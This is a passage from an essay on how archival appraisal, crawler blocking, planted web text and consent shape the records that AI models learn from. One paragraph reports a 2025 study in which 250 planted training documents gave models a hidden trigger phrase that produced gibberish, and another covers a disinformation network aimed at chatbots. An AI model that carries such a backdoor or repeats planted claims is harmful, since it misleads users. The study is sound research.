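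The UK government's *AI Insights* goes further with an idea it describes as in its infancy. A department could keep a daily AI summary of each official's chat messages and routinely delete most of the messages. The department would instruct the model to leave out personal and social conversation. This would save a lot of space and protect some private remarks, but officials often voice doubts about a policy during casual chats, and the summary could omit those doubts. Unlike deleting a worthless file, this would also leave a summary that later readers might mistake for a fair account.

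### Finding people whom archivists overlooked

AI can also make old archives more representative. The Dutch East India Company's wills mention many people whom the nineteenth-century index left out. Luthra and colleagues explain that notaries' records are so rich because notaries in Batavia, now Jakarta, had to serve everyone, including enslaved people, who made up about half of the population. Historians can therefore use these records to learn about people who left almost no papers of their own.

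Software transcribes the handwriting, and a second program labels mentions of people, including those referred to without a name, such as somebody's wife. A researcher can search for those mentions instead of reading every page.

Both steps make mistakes. Luthra and colleagues cite an earlier test on similar Dutch records in which the software found 76% of the names, and 73% of the names it returned were correct. If a set of documents contained 1,000 names, it would find about 760, miss 240 and return about 280 false matches. That is good enough for a search tool, because a historian can check each result against the page, but it would be a poor basis for counting how many enslaved people appear in the wills. Enslaved people may be especially hard to trace because owners often renamed them, so one person can look like two.

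Even with a better index, the wills describe enslaved people only in other people's words, sometimes as goods for sale. Luthra and colleagues warn that descendants who search such records for their ancestors' voices often end up disappointed and angry. The historian Marjoleine Kars, however, used 900 testimonies from enslaved people whom the Dutch interrogated after a revolt that began in 1763 in Berbice, in South America. These witnesses spoke under pressure, but they described their own experiences.

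Digitising these papers also makes them available as training text. The archival scholar Michelle Caswell argues against treating archives as data, partly because doing so can strip records of their context. That seems a good reason to keep each description attached to its source, but not a reason to leave the wills unindexed.

### Publishers, crawlers and the Internet Archive

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers not to copy their pages. Crawlers can ignore it, but many comply. *Consent in Crisis*, the Data Provenance Initiative's 2024 audit, examined about 14,000 web domains that appear in common training corpora. Between 2023 and 2024, new robots.txt rules restricted about 5% of the text in the C4 corpus, and 28% of the text from its most important, actively maintained sources. Websites' terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4. Developers who respected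 these restrictions could no longer collect the same pages, though existing copies of the corpus still contained them.

Publishers have begun to block the Internet Archive, whose Wayback Machine lets people look up old versions of web pages. Deck and Tameez (2026) describe in *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access* how large American newspaper chains followed The New York Times and The Guardian. The publishers fear that AI companies will take their articles from the archive instead of from their websites. Techdirt notes that many of the 340 sites belong to five of the country's seven largest local news publishers. heise online's *Fighting AI training* reports that some European media are blocking the archive too.

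The effect of crawler blocking on training corpora depends on which sites do it. If local news made up 10% of new web pages and half of it became unavailable, its share of the available pages would fall to about 5.3%. Publishers of original reporting have more reason to block crawlers than people who fill websites with AI-written posts, so blocking probably increases the share of AI-written text. Large AI companies can still pay publishers for access, but universities and small developers often can't, which gives the richest companies more control over what models learn from journalism.

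The loss to web archives is harder to reverse, because nobody in 2035 can archive a page as it stood in 2026. A newspaper may keep its own files, but they can disappear if it closes. Archived copies also provide reliable dates, which researchers need to separate older human writing from newer AI text. In the road example, a local reporter might have mentioned the objection about the clinic. If the newspaper blocks archives and later closes, the council's AI summary could become the only surviving account.

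Techdirt's *Blocking The Internet Archive Won’t Stop AI* (2026) compares blocking the archive to a newspaper refusing to let libraries keep copies. The comparison is good but incomplete, because no company could copy every article in a library's bound newspapers in an afternoon. Mark Graham, who runs the Wayback Machine, states his view in the title of Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026). A Nieman Lab newsletter quotes the data editor J. Emory Parker, who hated the decision to block the archive but called it "rational" because AI scraping breaks the informal agreement that web archives relied on. As a compromise, the archive could copy articles now but delay public access for several years. Historians would have to wait, and publishers would have to trust the archive to keep the copies secure.

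### Text written to influence models

Some people add text to the web that could influence models, whether or not they intend it to. Wikipedia's volunteers argue in public about what an article should include, and readers can look up earlier versions. Elon Musk's company xAI launched the online encyclopedia Grokipedia in October 2025 and uses its own model to write the articles. Readers can suggest changes but can't edit the text. This gives one company unusual control over a large reference work. Grokipedia's encyclopedic style may also help its articles pass quality filters, unless developers exclude the site by name.

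Others publish mainly for machines. The Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites, has few human readers. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. A later study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* found Russian disinformation in only 5% of chatbots' answers, and suggested that chatbots cite such sites mainly when better sources are scarce. Chatbots can also find these pages through web search, so neither test shows that the network changed what a model learned in training.

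Planted text can affect training, at least in a narrow way. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute added 250 documents to models' training text. That was enough to make the models produce gibberish after a particular phrase, and models with 13 billion parameters needed no more documents than much smaller ones. Changing what a model learns about a well-known war would probably be much harder, because the planted text would compete with thousands of honest accounts, whereas a dispute over a village road may have only one or two.

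### Collecting what is missing

Archivists' first remedy is to document their appraisal decisions, so that others can see what an institution kept and why. The Cabinet Office already does part of this by saving its search code and deletion lists. A corpus builder could do the same for each filter and keep a random sample of the rejected pages. This would cost little compared with training a model, but it would only reveal a loss, which somebody would still have to correct.

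The second remedy is to plan collections around people who are missing, as Jo and Gebru proposed for machine learning. A council that rarely hears from disabled residents could pay an interviewer to visit them, rather than wait for them to speak at meetings. This is expensive, and the council has to know who is disabled before it can tell that they are missing, so it may have to create a sensitive list of disabled residents.

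Community control would give the people concerned more say in what is recorded, who may read it and whether anyone may train a model on it. In his later work, Cook envisaged archivists deciding on the value of records together with people outside the profession. A community may well notice errors that an outsider would miss, but its leaders may prefer to leave out dissenters. If the community refuses to allow training on its records, models will continue to learn about it mainly from what outsiders write.

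### Keeping AI output as evidence

AI-written text is excellent evidence of what AI systems told people, though it doesn't reliably show what people would have written without AI. A historian of the 2020s will want to know what chatbots said about vaccines or divorce. The New Zealand government suggests that agencies may need to keep a representative sample of conversations with their public chatbots, especially where a chatbot does work that a person used to do.

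Even a fair sample would miss some rare questions. An agency could also deliberately keep unusual conversations, but these are often the easiest to connect to a particular person.

Cohen (2026), in *Scholarship Will Soon Be Much Harder to Save*, describes Claude Science, an Anthropic product that combines a chatbot with scientific databases, computing power and AI assistants that check a researcher's work. Libraries already struggle to preserve the data behind published papers, and they must now decide whether to keep the assistants' instructions and comments as well. Later scholars can't rerun the work if the company has withdrawn the model, and without these records they may not be able to tell which ideas came from the researcher. Archives should clearly label any they keep, or a future developer could mistake them for human writing.

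### When absence is a choice

Some people don't want to be recorded, though all these proposals treat a missing record as a loss. Kieran Hegarty, who studied national web archives, warned against assuming that every silence is a "gap" to fill, because absence can "reflect people expressing agency". It is reasonable to delete a teenage blog, or to speak at a support group only on condition that nobody takes notes. Privacy advocates also point out that a record can harm someone long after its original purpose has passed. Better records of a group also make its members easier to watch, even if they may make the group easier to help.

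An institution can also forbid recording to protect people. Britain's welfare department, the DWP, forbids staff to record or transcribe conversations with the public without special permission. This spares claimants a permanent recording of a difficult conversation, but the remaining account is then likely to be the official's, which claimants may have good reason to dispute.

Asking for consent can also make a collection less representative. Suppose an archive invites 100 members of a minority and 900 other people to contribute one story each. If 60% of the minority members refuse because they fear surveillance, and 20% of the others refuse, the archive receives 40 stories from the minority and 720 from everyone else. The minority's share falls from 10% to about 5%. A corpus builder could restore it by counting each of the 40 stories twice, without overriding anyone's refusal. But the people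 who agreed may differ from those who refused, especially in their views on surveillance, and counting their stories twice can't correct for that.

An archive can also record refusals. It could publish how many people in each group declined, so that later readers don't assume those people had nothing to say. Council minutes could state that one speaker asked to have their remarks left out. In a small village even that sentence might identify the speaker, so the clerk should ask them before including it.
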